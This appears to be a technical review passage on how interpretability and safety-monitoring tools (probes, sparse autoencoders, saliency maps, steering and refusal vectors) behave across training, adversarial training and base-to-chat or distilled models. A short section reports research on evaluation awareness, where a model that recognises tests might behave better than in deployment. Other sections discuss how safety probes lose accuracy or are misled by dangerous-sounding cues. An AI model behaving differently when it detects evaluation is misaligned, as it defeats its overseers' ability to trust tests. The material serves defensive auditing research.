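A model's internal arrangement can go on changing long after its behaviour has stopped improving. Truong (2026), in *At-Grok Is Not Converged*, followed small networks through grokking on arithmetic modulo 59 and kept training them for up to 200,000 steps. The measurement was the effective rank of the embedding, the table that turns each input number into a list of 128 values. Effective rank is roughly the number of directions that the table really uses:

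effective rank = exp(−Σ *sᵢ* ln *sᵢ*)

Here *sᵢ* is the share of the table's total variation that lies along direction *i*. The rank is 10 if ten directions split the variation equally, and close to 1 if one direction has nearly all of it.

Truong measured the rank when accuracy on unseen examples first reached 90%, and again after much longer training. In the main experiments, which used a simple two-layer network, the first measurement was 3 to 5 times too high. In the runs that generalized fastest, the rank fell from about 50 to about 7. The drop took at least 10,000 more steps, and typically about as many as the network had needed to generalize.

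Measuring early can also miss a difference between two models. Truong held the overall size of the weights at a different fixed level in each set of runs. At the two lowest levels on the addition task, the ranks were 46 and 48 at the moment of generalization, and 42 and 12 after long training. A researcher who measured only the first time would have thought the two solutions were nearly identical, but the network that stayed at 42 had never fully generalized.

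The overstatement was smaller in a one-layer transformer, at 1.3 to 1.5 times, and it also appeared in networks trained with ordinary weight decay. Its size depended partly on the architecture. In a plain transformer, 87% of the compression had already happened when the network generalized. After Truong added layer normalization, a step that rescales activations and that most language models include in some form, the figure was 25%. That comparison used few random seeds, so the direction is more reliable than the exact figures. Truong also found no general rule linking weight size to final rank. In the two-layer network, larger weights always went with a lower final rank, but this pattern disappeared in the transformer.

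Effective rank describes the same activation space that probes and SAEs read, though it is not itself an oversight tool. An SAE fitted just as a network generalizes could describe an arrangement that disappears with further training. Nobody has tested this on these networks, but there is other evidence that they continue to reorganize. In *ExPLAIND*, Eichin, Du and colleagues (2026) split a trained model's predictions into contributions from each training step, with a separate term for weight decay. In a transformer that grokked modular addition, they found a late phase in which the input and output layers aligned with a way of processing the numbers that the network had learned earlier.

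A large language model learns different skills at different times, so it has no single moment of generalization. *Position* (Biderman, Khan and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that particular skills can improve suddenly while the overall loss curve stays smooth. A flat loss therefore doesn't show that the part of the model an auditor cares about has settled. Repeating the measurement at several later checkpoints is a better test, but it can still miss a late change. In some of Truong's runs with weak weight decay, the rank held steady at about 22 and then collapsed to about 4 much later in training.

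### Probes improve over pretraining

The evidence on probes from language models is direct and mostly encouraging. In *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes*, Wu and Wei (2026) trained probes on 20 base models, using between 32 and a million labelled examples. They built six datasets, on truth, sycophancy, policy violations, harmful requests, jailbreaks and prompt injection, from pairs of texts that differ only in the part that decides the label. In the truth dataset, for example, one statement names the military branch a person served in, and the other names a different branch. They measured probe error as 1 − AUC, so guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect probe gives 0.

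Most of their work compares finished models of different sizes. With a million labels, the error follows a power law in the number of weights *N*, counted in billions:

*E*(*N*) = *A* × *N*^(−α)

For truth probes that read every layer of the Qwen2.5 models, *A* is 0.15 and α is 0.22, so each doubling of model size reduces the error by about 14%. The measured error fell from 0.18 in the smallest model, with half a billion weights, to 0.056 in the largest, with 72 billion. A second law describes what happens with only *D* labels:

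*E*(*N*, *D*) = *E*(*N*) + (0.5 − *E*(*N*)) × *B* / (*B* + *D*√*N*)

*B* is about 3,400 for the same probes. For the model with 7 billion weights, the law gives an error of 0.32 with 1,000 labels and 0.10 with 100,000. Laws fitted on a family's smaller models predicted the next larger model's error to within 0.02 in 72% of cases.

Neither law includes the length of training, but a smaller experiment shows how much that length matters. Wu and Wei used a million labels to fit truth probes on successive checkpoints of OLMo-3, an open model family. The probes read only the last token at one layer.

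| Checkpoint | Probe error, 7 billion weights | Probe error, 32 billion weights |
|---|---|---|
| Early in pretraining | 0.286 | 0.177 |
| End of the first pretraining stage | 0.151 | 0.103 |
| End of the second stage | 0.105 | not given |
| Released base model | 0.111 | 0.072 |

The early checkpoints come from step 10,000 for the smaller model and step 15,000 for the larger. Between the two released models, the error fell by 18% for each doubling in size. At that rate, the smaller model improved as much during training as it would from nearly five doublings in size. Developers could therefore be far off for an unfinished checkpoint if they forecast a probe's performance from model size alone.

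Some of this improvement probably comes from the model learning more facts. A model can't represent a statement about someone's military service as true or false until it has learned the fact, so truth probes may benefit more from long training than probes for harmful requests. Wu and Wei also fitted every probe on the checkpoint it was tested on, so their results show that the signal became easier to read, but not that a probe fitted at step 10,000 would work on the released model. The smaller model's error rose slightly, from 0.105 to 0.111, so the last checkpoint isn't always the easiest to read.

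Stronger weight decay also tends to help newly fitted probes. Han and colleagues pretrained five groups of models from two families, with up to 4 billion weights, and changed only the weight decay within each group. They fitted linear probes to tell positive film reviews from negative ones and to sort news articles by topic. The probes were generally more accurate at every layer in models trained with stronger weight decay. This pattern held in all five groups, including one overtrained on 140 tokens per weight. However, small increases in weight decay sometimes made no difference or slightly reduced accuracy.

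In that overtrained group, the usual weight decay of 0.1 gave a lower loss on unseen text (2.609) than settings of 0.3 (2.621) and 1.0 (2.706), but a different setting favoured probes. A developer who chooses weight decay to minimize the loss may therefore produce a model that is somewhat harder to probe. Sentiment and news topics are much easier to read than deception or hidden intent, so it's unclear how much this would matter for a safety probe.

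### Tools on untrained models

A tool that gives plausible output on an untrained model can't be relied on to show what a model learned in training. Some saliency methods have this flaw. Dombrowski, Anders and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Robust Explanations for Deep Neural Networks*, describe tests in which Adebayo and colleagues (2018) replaced an image classifier's weights or scrambled the labels in its training data. Some methods still produced attractive maps that hardly changed. A map that traces a bird's outline, for example, can look like an explanation just because the outline is in the photograph. *Interpreting Adversarially Trained Convolutional Neural Networks* (2019) reports that the only methods to pass were variants of the plain gradient and of Grad-CAM, which highlights image regions using the gradients of a late layer.

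SAEs have a similar problem. Researchers use automatic scores to judge whether SAE features are understandable, but *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) reports that these scores don't distinguish a trained transformer from one with random weights. This is probably because a random network still carries information about its input. An SAE can find a feature that is active on one word, and a labelling model can describe that feature correctly, even though the network has learned nothing.

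These results show that an appealing saliency map or a high SAE score is weak evidence, and that a copy of the model with random weights is a useful control. They do not show that the tools give the same output on trained and untrained models. A second control for SAEs is to fit more than one on the same checkpoint. Biderman and colleagues cite work showing that SAEs with different random starting points can learn different features, so a feature that appears only at the later of two checkpoints may come from the SAE's starting point rather than from the training between them.

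Probes are easier to check because the auditor has labels. On Wu and Wei's truth dataset, probes on the first layer of the Qwen2.5 models had errors of 0.40 to 0.48, close to guessing. Probes on later layers did much better, so they were reading something the models had computed from the words.

### Direct tests of gradient-based tools

Weight decay makes saliency maps more stable, at least in small image classifiers. Dombrowski and colleagues trained the same network with five strengths of weight decay on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs. They then added noise to the images, too faint to change the network's output much, and measured how closely the new saliency maps matched the originals. The match improved as weight decay increased. Moderate weight decay caused little or no loss of accuracy, but very strong weight decay reduced accuracy sharply.

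They also proved a bound that explains the result. For a fully connected network with smooth activation functions, the norms of the weight matrices limit the curvature of the output with respect to the input. In a three-layer network, halving every weight reduces the bound at least 16-fold. Lower curvature means the gradient changes less between nearby inputs. It also limits the error of a straight-line estimate, which suggests weight decay could help attribution patching too. But the bound is only an upper limit, and weight decay may shrink the effects along with the errors.

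A saliency map can be very stable even if it ignores the model's weights, so stability does not establish accuracy. In the network trained without any of the paper's measures for stabilizing explanations, plain-gradient maps made before and after adding the noise had an average correlation of 0.32. The figure was 0.78 for guided backpropagation, which discards negative gradients on the way back through the network. Yet of the two methods, only the plain gradient passed the tests with altered weights. The CIFAR-10 experiments therefore leave open whether weight decay makes saliency maps better at finding the pixels that matter.

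Curvature can also change as training continues. *Loss Curvature as a Sampling-Free Proxy for Memorization in Diffusion Models* (2026) measured the curvature of the loss with respect to the input in image generators. The average curvature over the training images tracked how much the model had memorized. The curvature on unseen images separated from the curvature on training images when the model began to memorize. If language models behave similarly, the error of a gradient estimate could depend on whether the prompt was in the training data. The study did not test attribution methods, so this too is a conjecture.

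There appears to be no published test of whether attribution patching becomes more or less accurate across checkpoints of one language model, or across weight-decay settings. According to Biderman and colleagues, most research on circuits examines one model, often at one checkpoint. They mention an exception, Tigges and colleagues (2024), who found that high-level mechanisms stay consistent across checkpoints and model sizes. That is encouraging for auditors who want to reuse an explanation from one checkpoint at another, but it doesn't show whether gradient estimates remain accurate.

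The claim that overtraining makes gradient-based tools fail on language models is therefore an inference. It holds only if logits or attention scores grow late in training and the auditor measures something that this growth saturates. Prieto and colleagues showed this growth only in small networks that had fitted all their training examples. An auditor can also avoid part of the problem by measuring logits. Researchers could test the claim directly on the available intermediate checkpoints of OLMo-3.

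## Does adversarial training make a model easier to read?

Adversarial training gives image classifiers cleaner saliency maps. In one small language model, it let a researcher account for nearly all of a behaviour using far fewer internal connections. In both cases the researchers ran their tools from scratch on the adversarially trained model, so the results don't show that a probe or sparse autoencoder trained on a standard model would still work on it.

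In adversarial training, the developer searches for small changes to each training input that raise the model's loss, then trains the model to answer correctly on the changed inputs. The search usually follows the gradient for several steps and keeps the change within a fixed size. Researchers call a model robust if it withstands these changes. The purpose is security, and the procedure doesn't reward a model for being easy to understand.

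### Why robust classifiers give cleaner maps

The saliency map of an ordinary image classifier often looks like noise. Tsipras and colleagues (2019) noticed that maps from adversarially trained classifiers looked much more like the objects in the photographs, and described this as an unexpected benefit of robustness. *On the Connection Between Adversarial Robustness and Saliency Map Interpretability* (Etmann, Lunz and colleagues, 2019) offered an explanation.

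It starts from a linear classifier, which multiplies each pixel by a weight, adds up the results and chooses between two classes by the sign of the total. Its weights are also its saliency map. If *x* is the image, *z* the weights and ‖*z*‖ their length as a vector, the smallest change that flips the decision has length

robustness = |*x* · *z*| / ‖*z*‖

For an image of two pixels with values 3 and 4, a linear classifier with weights of 3 and 4 has a robustness of 5, the highest possible for this image. With weights of 1 and 0 the robustness is 3, and with weights of 4 and −3 it is 0. For images of the same overall brightness, a more robust linear classifier therefore has a map that looks more like the image.

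Real networks follow this rule only on average. Etmann and colleagues trained classifiers on photographs and on handwritten digits with a penalty on large gradients, another way to make a network robust. The match between image and map rose with robustness, although it levelled off on the digits. The link was stronger in models that behaved more linearly. They also warned against equating a match with an explanation. A black pixel has the value 0, so it adds nothing to *x* · *z* whatever score the map gives it, even though a missing stroke can distinguish a 3 from an 8.

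Maps from robust classifiers are often sparse as well, with most scores close to zero. Lunk, Garreau and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining the Saliency Map Sparsity of Adversarially-Trained Neural Networks*, trace this to the usual rule for attacks, which lets the attacker change every pixel by up to a small amount ε. Such an attack can change the output *f* by about

ε × (|∂*f*/∂*x*₁| + |∂*f*/∂*x*₂| + …)

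When an attacker can change each input value by up to a fixed amount, adversarial training penalises the sum of the gradient's absolute values. The gradients (1, 0) and (0.7, 0.7) have almost the same length, but their sums are 1 and 1.4, so this training favours the one that contains a zero. If the limit is on the overall length of the change instead, the penalty depends on the gradient's length, and neither gradient has much advantage.

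Lunk and colleagues proved a version of this argument for networks with one hidden layer, using a close variant of adversarial training. The proof covers the limit in which data and neurons increase while the attack and the weight decay shrink. In deeper classifiers, training against per-pixel attacks also made the maps sparser, but training against length-limited attacks did not. So an auditor who knows only that a developer used adversarial training can't predict how the saliency maps will look.

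### Whether a cleaner map is more faithful

A faithful saliency map gives high scores to the pixels the model uses. Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi (2026), in *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps*, tested faithfulness by removing the highest-scoring pixels first and measuring how quickly accuracy fell. They compared standard and adversarially trained classifiers on three image datasets. Higher numbers in the table mean sparser or more faithful maps.

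| Images | Model | Sparsity, plain gradient | Faithfulness, plain gradient | Faithfulness, integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | Standard | 0.54 | 0.22 | 0.32 |
| | Robust | 0.74 | 0.21 | 0.31 |
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | Standard | 0.49 | 0.20 | 0.42 |
| | Robust | 0.68 | 0.23 | 0.49 |
| ImageNette (larger photographs) | Standard | 0.51 | 0.13 | 0.33 |
| | Robust | 0.53 | 0.13 | 0.40 |

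Faithfulness improved modestly in three of the six comparisons and hardly changed in the others. The gains in faithfulness didn't match the gains in sparsity. The clothing maps became much sparser but no more faithful, while the integrated-gradients maps for ImageNette became more faithful but only slightly sparser.

People's trust rose much more than faithfulness did. Bhusal and colleagues showed plain-gradient maps for the clothing and CIFAR-10 images to 65 graduate students with experience in computer vision, without telling them which model each map came from. The students rated, from 1 to 5, how much they agreed that they trusted the model's classification based on the map. The average rating was 2.02 for standard models and 3.08 for robust ones. Faithfulness for the same kinds of map had gone from 0.22 to 0.21 and from 0.20 to 0.23. The robust models were also less accurate, scoring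 80.5% on CIFAR-10 compared with 90.9% for the standard models.

The maps' stability depends on the measure. When Bhusal and colleagues added noise to the images, the robust models' maps changed less in absolute terms but slightly more relative to the change in the logits. Part of the second result may be arithmetic, since the measure divides by the change in the logits, and adversarial training makes that change smaller.

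### Superposition

The argument that adversarial training also makes a model's internal activations easier to read depends on superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has dimensions. A layer with 20 dimensions fits only 20 directions at right angles to one another. It can store 100 features if their directions overlap, which works reasonably well as long as only a few features are active at once.

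The cost is interference. Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, write the reading along feature *j*'s direction as

reading of *j* = *aⱼ* + Σ *aᵢ* (*vⱼ* · *vᵢ*)

Here *a* is how active a feature is, *v* is its direction, and the sum runs over all the other features. Suppose 20 other features each overlap with *j* by 0.1. If one of them is active at strength 1, it adds 0.1 to the reading. If an attacker activates all 20 at strength 0.5, the features together add 1.0, and *j* appears fully active although it is absent. This interference could cause errors in both the model and a probe that reads *j*. If adversarial training reduces it, robust models should be easier to read.

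Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, tested the idea on toy networks that compress 100 features into 20 dimensions and then reconstruct them. Adversarial training reduced the number of features stored per dimension. In one pair of networks they examined closely, interference between features was about twice as high in the standard network as in the adversarially trained one.

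Gorton and Lewis's evidence from a real network is less direct, because nobody knows the network's true features. They fitted SAEs to versions of ResNet18, an image classifier, and found that with the same number of active features, the SAEs rebuilt the activations of more robust versions more accurately. They read this as a sign of less superposition and could think of no other explanation. Another possibility is that the activations of more robust versions vary mainly along fewer directions, which would also make them easier to rebuild, however many features share those directions.

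Adversarial training may reduce superposition by making the network drop some features. In *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, Elimadi (2026) used the same kind of toy network but made 30 features strong, multiplying their values by 6, and the other 70 weak, multiplying theirs by 0.2. The adversarially trained networks dropped exactly the 70 weak features at all four levels of sparsity tested. The standard networks kept all 100 features at two of those levels.

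The result is clear-cut partly because of how Elimadi designed the test. The four levels come from a range in which adversarial training was already known to drop more features. With these settings, the attack can shift an input by roughly five to eight times the value of an active weak feature, which is enough to erase the feature. Features in a real model can be fragile without being thirty times weaker than the rest, as they are in this test.

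In *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025) found that adversarial training can also increase the number of features. They counted effective features in image classifiers by applying the same type of formula as Truong's effective rank to each SAE feature's share of the total activation. Adversarial training raised the count by up to 100% on two-class tasks and lowered it by up to 60% on ten-class tasks. Wider networks tended to gain features and narrower ones tended to lose them.

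Bereska and colleagues conclude that a network with spare capacity adds features for defense, while one without it has to discard some. Both effects can occur in the same network. In a ResNet-18 trained on ten classes, the early layers lost up to half their features while the deepest layers gained up to four times as many. Some results don't fit this explanation, such as feature counts that rose under moderate attacks and fell below their starting point under strong ones.

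This may explain part of the disagreement, since the ResNet18 that Gorton and Lewis studied had to distinguish 1,000 classes and so had less spare capacity. But the two groups also used different measures, and both depend on how well the SAEs fit. A language model has far more to represent than any of these classifiers, which suggests that adversarial training would make it lose features, although Bereska and colleagues didn't test this.

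Robustness is therefore a poor guide to how much superposition a model has. Stevinson and colleagues showed that superposition is enough to make a network vulnerable, but did not show that vulnerability always comes from it. They also found that stronger weight decay reduced an image model's representation from 29 effective dimensions to 6, and that attacks then followed the interference between classes much more closely. In the language models that Han and colleagues trained, weight decay generally helped newly fitted probes, so a training choice that makes one property easier to read may increase interference elsewhere.

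### An experiment on GPT-2 Small

A model with fewer features may still combine them in complicated ways. Elimadi (2026), in *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way*, tested whether adversarial training simplifies a model's computation as well as its features. Every version started from the released GPT-2 Small (124 million weights) and trained on the same billion tokens of web text in the same order.

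The standard version trained normally, while half of the main robust version's training loss came from attacked text. The attack used a ten-step search to shift each token's starting vector by up to 10% of the average vector length. After training, the same attack raised the loss by 0.36 in the robust version and by 1.64 in the standard one. This attack limits the length of the change, so the explanation for sparse saliency maps doesn't apply here.

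The task was indirect object identification, used in earlier work on attribution patching, in which the model has to name the person who receives the bag. The standard model chose the right name on 99.6% of prompts and the robust model on 99.4%, so a difference in accuracy is unlikely to explain a difference between their circuits.

Elimadi fitted a new SAE to each version's residual stream at the input to block 8. Each SAE had 12,288 features, with an average of 32 active per token. The robust version's SAE reconstructed the activations with 2.7% less error. At the tokens that matter for the task, 1,196 of its features were active on at least one prompt, 26% fewer than the standard version's 1,612. The counts were similar for SAEs trained from two other random starting points.

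The next step was to find the circuit itself. An edge is a connection that carries one component's output to a later component, and GPT-2 Small has 32,491 of them between its attention heads and MLP blocks. Elimadi ranked the edges with a form of attribution patching that averages the gradient over five points, much as integrated gradients does. The circuit keeps the top *k* edges, and all the others carry the values they would have if the two names were swapped. The faithfulness of the circuit is

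*F*(*k*) = (*M*(top *k* edges) − *M*(no edges)) / (*M*(all edges) − *M*(no edges))

*M* is the logit of the right name minus the logit of the wrong one. The full model scores 100%, and a model with no edges kept scores 0%. For each level, the table gives the first edge count tested that reached it.

| Faithfulness | Standard version | Robust version |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 512 | 1,000 |
| 80% | 1,000 | 1,000 |
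| 85% | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 90% | 4,000 | 1,000 |
| 95% | 16,000 | 2,000 |

Which version needs fewer edges depends on the faithfulness target, because the two curves have different shapes. The standard version recovers more of the behaviour at first, 73% with its 512 most important edges compared with 61% for the robust version. At 1,000 edges the robust version leads, 91% to 87%. The standard version then gains only four points over the next 7,000 edges. Its curve is so flat there that a slightly higher target requires many more edges, so a modest difference in faithfulness becomes a large difference in circuit size. Elimadi regards anything below 85% as too incomplete to count as a circuit, so at 70%, where the standard version leads, both explanations are only partial.

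The size of the robust version's advantage is less certain than it appears in the table. Elimadi tested only 16 edge counts, roughly doubling each time, so the true ratio at 90% faithfulness could be anywhere from about 2 to nearly 8. At the 95% threshold, the robust circuit reaches 97% with 2,000 edges, but it drops to 92% with 4,000 before rising to 98% with 8,000. Such dips are possible because the ranking doesn't account for whether an edge helps or hurts the right answer. If an auditor required faithfulness to stay above 95% as more edges were added, the robust version would need 8,000 edges and the standard one 16,000, reducing the advantage from eightfold to twofold.

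It's also unclear why the standard curve flattens. The standard model may spread the last part of the behaviour over thousands of weak edges. Alternatively, the gradient estimates may rank its edges badly, so some important ones enter the circuit late. Adversarial training could plausibly make those estimates more accurate by making the output less curved. The robust circuit would then look smaller because the tool works better on it. Elimadi notes that the result concerns the smallest circuit this method recovers, which may not be the smallest that exists. Exact activation patching on the edges that the two rankings place differently would help distinguish the explanations.

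The robust model's advantage at high faithfulness did recur in other runs. Three additional robust versions, which differed in attack strength or the attack's share of the loss, needed 1,000 or 2,000 edges for 90% faithfulness and 2,000 for 95%. In a second pair, trained on a different collection of web text, the robust model needed 1,000 edges for 90% and 2,000 for 95%, while the standard model needed 4,000 and 8,000.

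These results come from one small model and one task on which the versions performed equally well. On a second task, choosing a year later than the one in the prompt, the robust version was worse, scoring 0.442 against 0.671 on a scale where 1 is perfect. It used fewer SAE features there too, but that could be because it was worse at the task. Elimadi ran the circuit search once per model, on 200 prompts, and didn't measure how much the edge counts would vary with other prompts.

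### Moving a tool from a standard model to a robust one

An auditor who fits new tools to a robust model may have somewhat less to examine, depending on how complete an explanation they want. With the robust GPT-2, an auditor would have had fewer edges to check when accounting for 95% of a behaviour, but would have gained nothing when looking only for its main components. Comparing circuits at one level of completeness could support either conclusion, so an auditor should report results at several levels.

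Elimadi fitted a separate SAE to each version, so feature 500 in one has no particular relation to feature 500 in the other. The 26% reduction doesn't show whether an SAE saved from the standard version would reconstruct the robust version's activations, or whether its feature labels would still be correct. Many directions may have survived a billion tokens of further training, since both versions started from the same checkpoint, but the experiment didn't measure this.

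Similar behaviour under attack wouldn't settle the question either. Stevinson and colleagues proved that, in a simple linear network, rotating all the feature directions together leaves the best attacks unchanged, even though it would break a saved probe.

Some evidence suggests that adversarial training rearranges a model's representation of refusal, which safety tools use. *Latent Adversarial Training Improves the Representation of Refusal* (2025) examined Llama 2 7B after adversarial training that disturbed its internal activations. Two directions accounted for about 75% of the variation in the differences between its activations on harmful and harmless prompts. That share was lower after ordinary safety fine-tuning and after adversarial training that disturbed the token vectors instead. An auditor should therefore recompute a refusal vector after adversarial training, and even when moving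 between models that had different kinds of adversarial training.

Refitting can't recover a feature that the model no longer stores. Adversarial training removes fragile features from the toy networks. If it does the same in language models, the auditor would need to test the behaviour directly to find out whether the model has lost the ability or now produces the same behaviour from other features.

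## Do tools built on a base model work on the chat and distilled models made from it?

Probes fitted on a base model often keep working on the chat and reasoning models built from it, even though the extra training rotates the directions the probes read. SAEs usually keep working too, but in one model they failed badly. Steering vectors are less dependable, because the new model can keep a direction but use it differently.

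Reusing a tool saves an auditor from labelling prompts, collecting activations and fitting the tool again for every release. Reuse depends on what Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, calls the preserved-representation assumption. For a probe that detects harmful requests, this is the assumption that the chat or distilled model represents harmfulness similarly enough to the base model for the old probe to still separate harmful prompts from harmless ones.

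### A test on eight successors

Tsatsos took four base models with 7 to 32 billion weights and tested two models made from each, the developer's own chat model and a reasoning model from DeepSeek. DeepSeek made the reasoning models by distillation, fine-tuning each base model on about 800,000 examples prepared with its larger model R1. Each distilled model started from its base model's weights and kept the same dimensions, so a probe built on the base model can run on it.

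Tsatsos trained the probes on XSTest, a public set of 250 safe and 200 unsafe prompts. Safe and unsafe prompts share alarming words, such as "kill" in "How can I kill a Python process?" and "How can I kill a person?". Each probe used activations from one layer, averaged over the last eight tokens of the prompt, and Tsatsos tested it only on types of prompt left out of its training. Tsatsos also measured how far the safety direction, which is the average activation on unsafe prompts minus the average on safe ones, had rotated in each successor.

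| Base model | AUC on base | Change, distilled | Rotation, distilled | Change, chat | Rotation, chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 0.878 | −0.003 | 34.9° | −0.006 | 33.6° |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.908 | −0.011 | 35.1° | +0.017 | 24.2° |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.899 | +0.003 | 31.2° | +0.027 | 17.4° |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.931 | +0.010 | 30.5° | +0.006 | 17.1° |

The safety direction rotated by 17 to 35 degrees, yet the AUC changed by only −0.011 to +0.027. On prompts from another benchmark, OR-Bench, it changed by −0.015 to +0.053.

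Those figures compare each successor with its base model, so they don't show how much better a new probe would have done. On XSTest, probes fitted on the successors scored 0.006 to 0.033 higher than the reused ones. On OR-Bench, refitting would have raised the score by about 0.06 for the chat versions of Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-14B, but lowered it for the chat version of Qwen2.5-Math-7B. An auditor who reuses a probe can expect roughly its old accuracy, but may miss an improvement from refitting.

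The test also left out some changes that would occur in practice. Tsatsos gave every model plain text, without the markers that normally surround a user's message in a chat model's input. All the distilled models came from one recipe, and both 32-billion-weight successors and their base ran with 4-bit weights. Tsatsos also looked at models trained only by reinforcement learning (RL), but their activations were too close to the base model's to test whether a probe could be reused (the cosine similarity was at least 0.9998). Other RL runs probably change activations more, since a frozen probe's score fell clearly in the coding run described earlier.

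### How a probe survives a 30-degree rotation

A linear probe responds only to the part of an activation that lies along its own direction, *w*. Suppose that safe and unsafe prompts form two round clouds of equal spread, with their centres a distance *D* apart along *w*. If further training rotates the line between the centres by an angle θ, the clouds are still *D* apart, but the distance along *w* is now

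*D* × cos θ

At 30 degrees the cosine is 0.87, so the probe keeps 87% of the separation. At 60 degrees it keeps half, and at 90 degrees it keeps none.

The AUC falls more slowly than the separation. Let *d*′ be the distance between the two classes' average scores, divided by the spread of the scores within a class. If the scores follow bell curves,

AUC = Φ(*d*′ / √2)

where Φ(*x*) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below *x*. An AUC of 0.93 corresponds to a *d*′ of 2.09. Keeping 87% of that leaves 1.81, which gives an AUC of 0.90. A rotation that looks large therefore costs a good probe only about 0.03.

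On the distilled models, the reused probes kept 88% to 98% of the separation that a new probe achieved, more than the 82% to 86% predicted from the angles. This pattern comes from only four models, and it didn't hold for the chat models, where the probes kept more than predicted in two cases and less in the other two.

The angle can overstate or understate how much the old probe loses, because real clouds aren't round. After a 30-degree rotation, the difference between the centres has a part of 0.87 along *w* and a part of 0.5 along a new direction perpendicular to *w*. If the prompts are twice as spread out along the new direction as along *w*, the old probe keeps 96% of the separation a new probe could achieve, but if they are half as spread out, it keeps only 65%.

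*w* also usually differs from the safety direction, because fitting a probe takes the spread of the data into account. The safety direction can therefore shift perpendicular to *w* without changing any scores. More generally, Lee and Kondor (2026) argue in *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* that models that represent the same concepts linearly share a space that linear probes can read, and that they may differ outside it.

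The rotation caused by distillation doesn't seem to be specific to the safety direction. Tsatsos built 38 comparison directions from labels unrelated to safety, such as whether a prompt begins with "How", and distillation rotated them by similar amounts. The direction for prompt length rotated more than the safety direction in every model family. Since rotation of this size is normal and is a poor guide to a probe's accuracy, an auditor should test an old probe on labelled prompts run through the new model.

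### What the reused probes detect

A probe that detects harm poorly can still transfer well, because the successor may preserve the misleading cues the probe relies on. Tsatsos therefore compared the probes with classifiers that used only the prompt's text. On XSTest, the best of these classifiers, which used short character sequences, had an AUC of 0.728, far below the base probes' 0.878 to 0.931.

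The advantage shrank on OR-Bench, where the task was to separate toxic prompts from benign ones that sound dangerous. The base probes scored 0.669 to 0.840, compared with 0.640 for the text classifier. At their default threshold, the probes flagged 59% to 81% of the toxic prompts but also 29% to 42% of the benign ones. They flagged at most 3% of ordinary instructions, so the false positives came mainly from dangerous-sounding language.

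On the distilled models, the same probes flagged 38% to 68% of the benign but alarming prompts, although their AUC had hardly changed. When Tsatsos set the threshold to catch 90% of the unsafe prompts in XSTest, the same threshold caught only 19% to 34% of the toxic prompts in OR-Bench, even on the base models.

### Truth carries over better than refusal

Concepts that a model learns in pretraining should be the easiest to trace in the models made from it. Du, Li and colleagues (2025), in *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, fitted probes for the truth of simple statements, such as which country a city is in. On two fine-tuned versions of Llama-3.1-8B, the base model's probes were between 2.3 percentage points less accurate and 3.8 points more accurate than probes fitted on those versions. The base model's truth direction also steered the fine-tuned versions' answers between "true" and "false"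 about as well as their own directions did. Shrivastava and Holtzman (2025), in *Linearly Decoding Refused Knowledge in Aligned Language Models*, report that probes that predict a model's answers to questions about various occupations also often transfer from base to chat models.

Refusal did not carry over in the same way. Du and colleagues added refusal vectors to the chat model's activations on 100 harmless prompts. The chat model refused all of them with its own vector, but only 8% with the base model's.

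A likely reason is that the base model refused only 21% of harmful prompts, so the difference between its activations on harmful and harmless prompts must mostly reflect the prompts' content. In the chat model, that difference also reflects the decision to refuse. This would explain why Tsatsos's probes for harmful requests transferred, since a model can recognise a harmful request without refusing it.

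However, the base vector did work on a version of Llama fine-tuned with SFT only, producing refusals on 85% of the harmless prompts. That version's own vector then worked on the chat model, with 98% refusals, even though different developers had fine-tuned the two models separately. At least for refusal, a vector from another model fine-tuned from the same base can be more useful than one from the base itself.

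### Directions settle after supervised fine-tuning

The OLMo-3 checkpoints also show when one safety-relevant direction changes. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) studied whether models distinguish tests from ordinary use. A model that recognises a test might behave better in it than in deployment.

They computed a direction for the base model and for the checkpoints after SFT, after DPO and after reasoning training. Each direction came from 16 pairs of prompts, in which one prompt tells the model that it is talking to a real user and the other that it is talking to an AI evaluator. The directions from the three later checkpoints were almost identical, with cosine similarities of at least 0.998. Their similarity to the base model's direction was only 0.72 in the 7-billion-parameter model and 0.83 in the 32-billion-parameter model.

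The direction also separated benchmark questions from ordinary conversations better after SFT than before, and this changed little with further training. This suggests that an auditor who wants one probe for several post-training checkpoints should fit it after SFT. But Heidari and colleagues computed a new direction for each checkpoint and didn't test the base model's probe on the later ones. Tsatsos's probes still worked after rotations of up to 35 degrees, so the larger angles here don't prove that a base model's probe would fail.

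The near-perfect similarity may also be somewhat inflated, because Heidari and colleagues compared unscaled activations, in which a few coordinates with very large values can dominate the cosine. Tsatsos's unscaled cosines for the distilled version of Qwen2.5-Math-7B ranged from 0.63 to 0.99 depending on the prompts. For the main results, Tsatsos divided each coordinate by its usual spread to keep the large ones from dominating.

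The effect of steering along a direction can change during training even if the direction itself is stable. Steering along the evaluation-awareness direction changed how often the OLMo-3 models mentioned being tested, and this effect grew with each training stage. A steering strength chosen after SFT could therefore be too high for the final model.

*Refusal geometry reflects refusal training* (2026) found a similar pattern for refusal in released OLMo checkpoints. The usual method found no working refusal direction in the base model but did find one in the SFT checkpoint, and the directions at later stages stayed closely aligned with the SFT direction.

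### The post-training method changes how refusal works

Developers can use several methods to teach the same base model to refuse, and the resulting models differ internally. In *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026) fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen3-8B by three methods: plain SFT, SFT on examples that reason about a request before answering it, and ORPO, a form of preference training.

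In all three models, the refusal directions from plain SFT and ORPO were more similar to each other than to the direction from reasoning-based training. In Llama and Qwen, the difference between harmful and harmless prompts was greatest in the middle layers after SFT or ORPO, but grew gradually through the network after reasoning-based training. A tool placed at the best layer for one version may therefore be at a poor layer for another. In Llama, the component with the largest effect in activation patching was an attention head after plain SFT and an MLP block after reasoning-based training.

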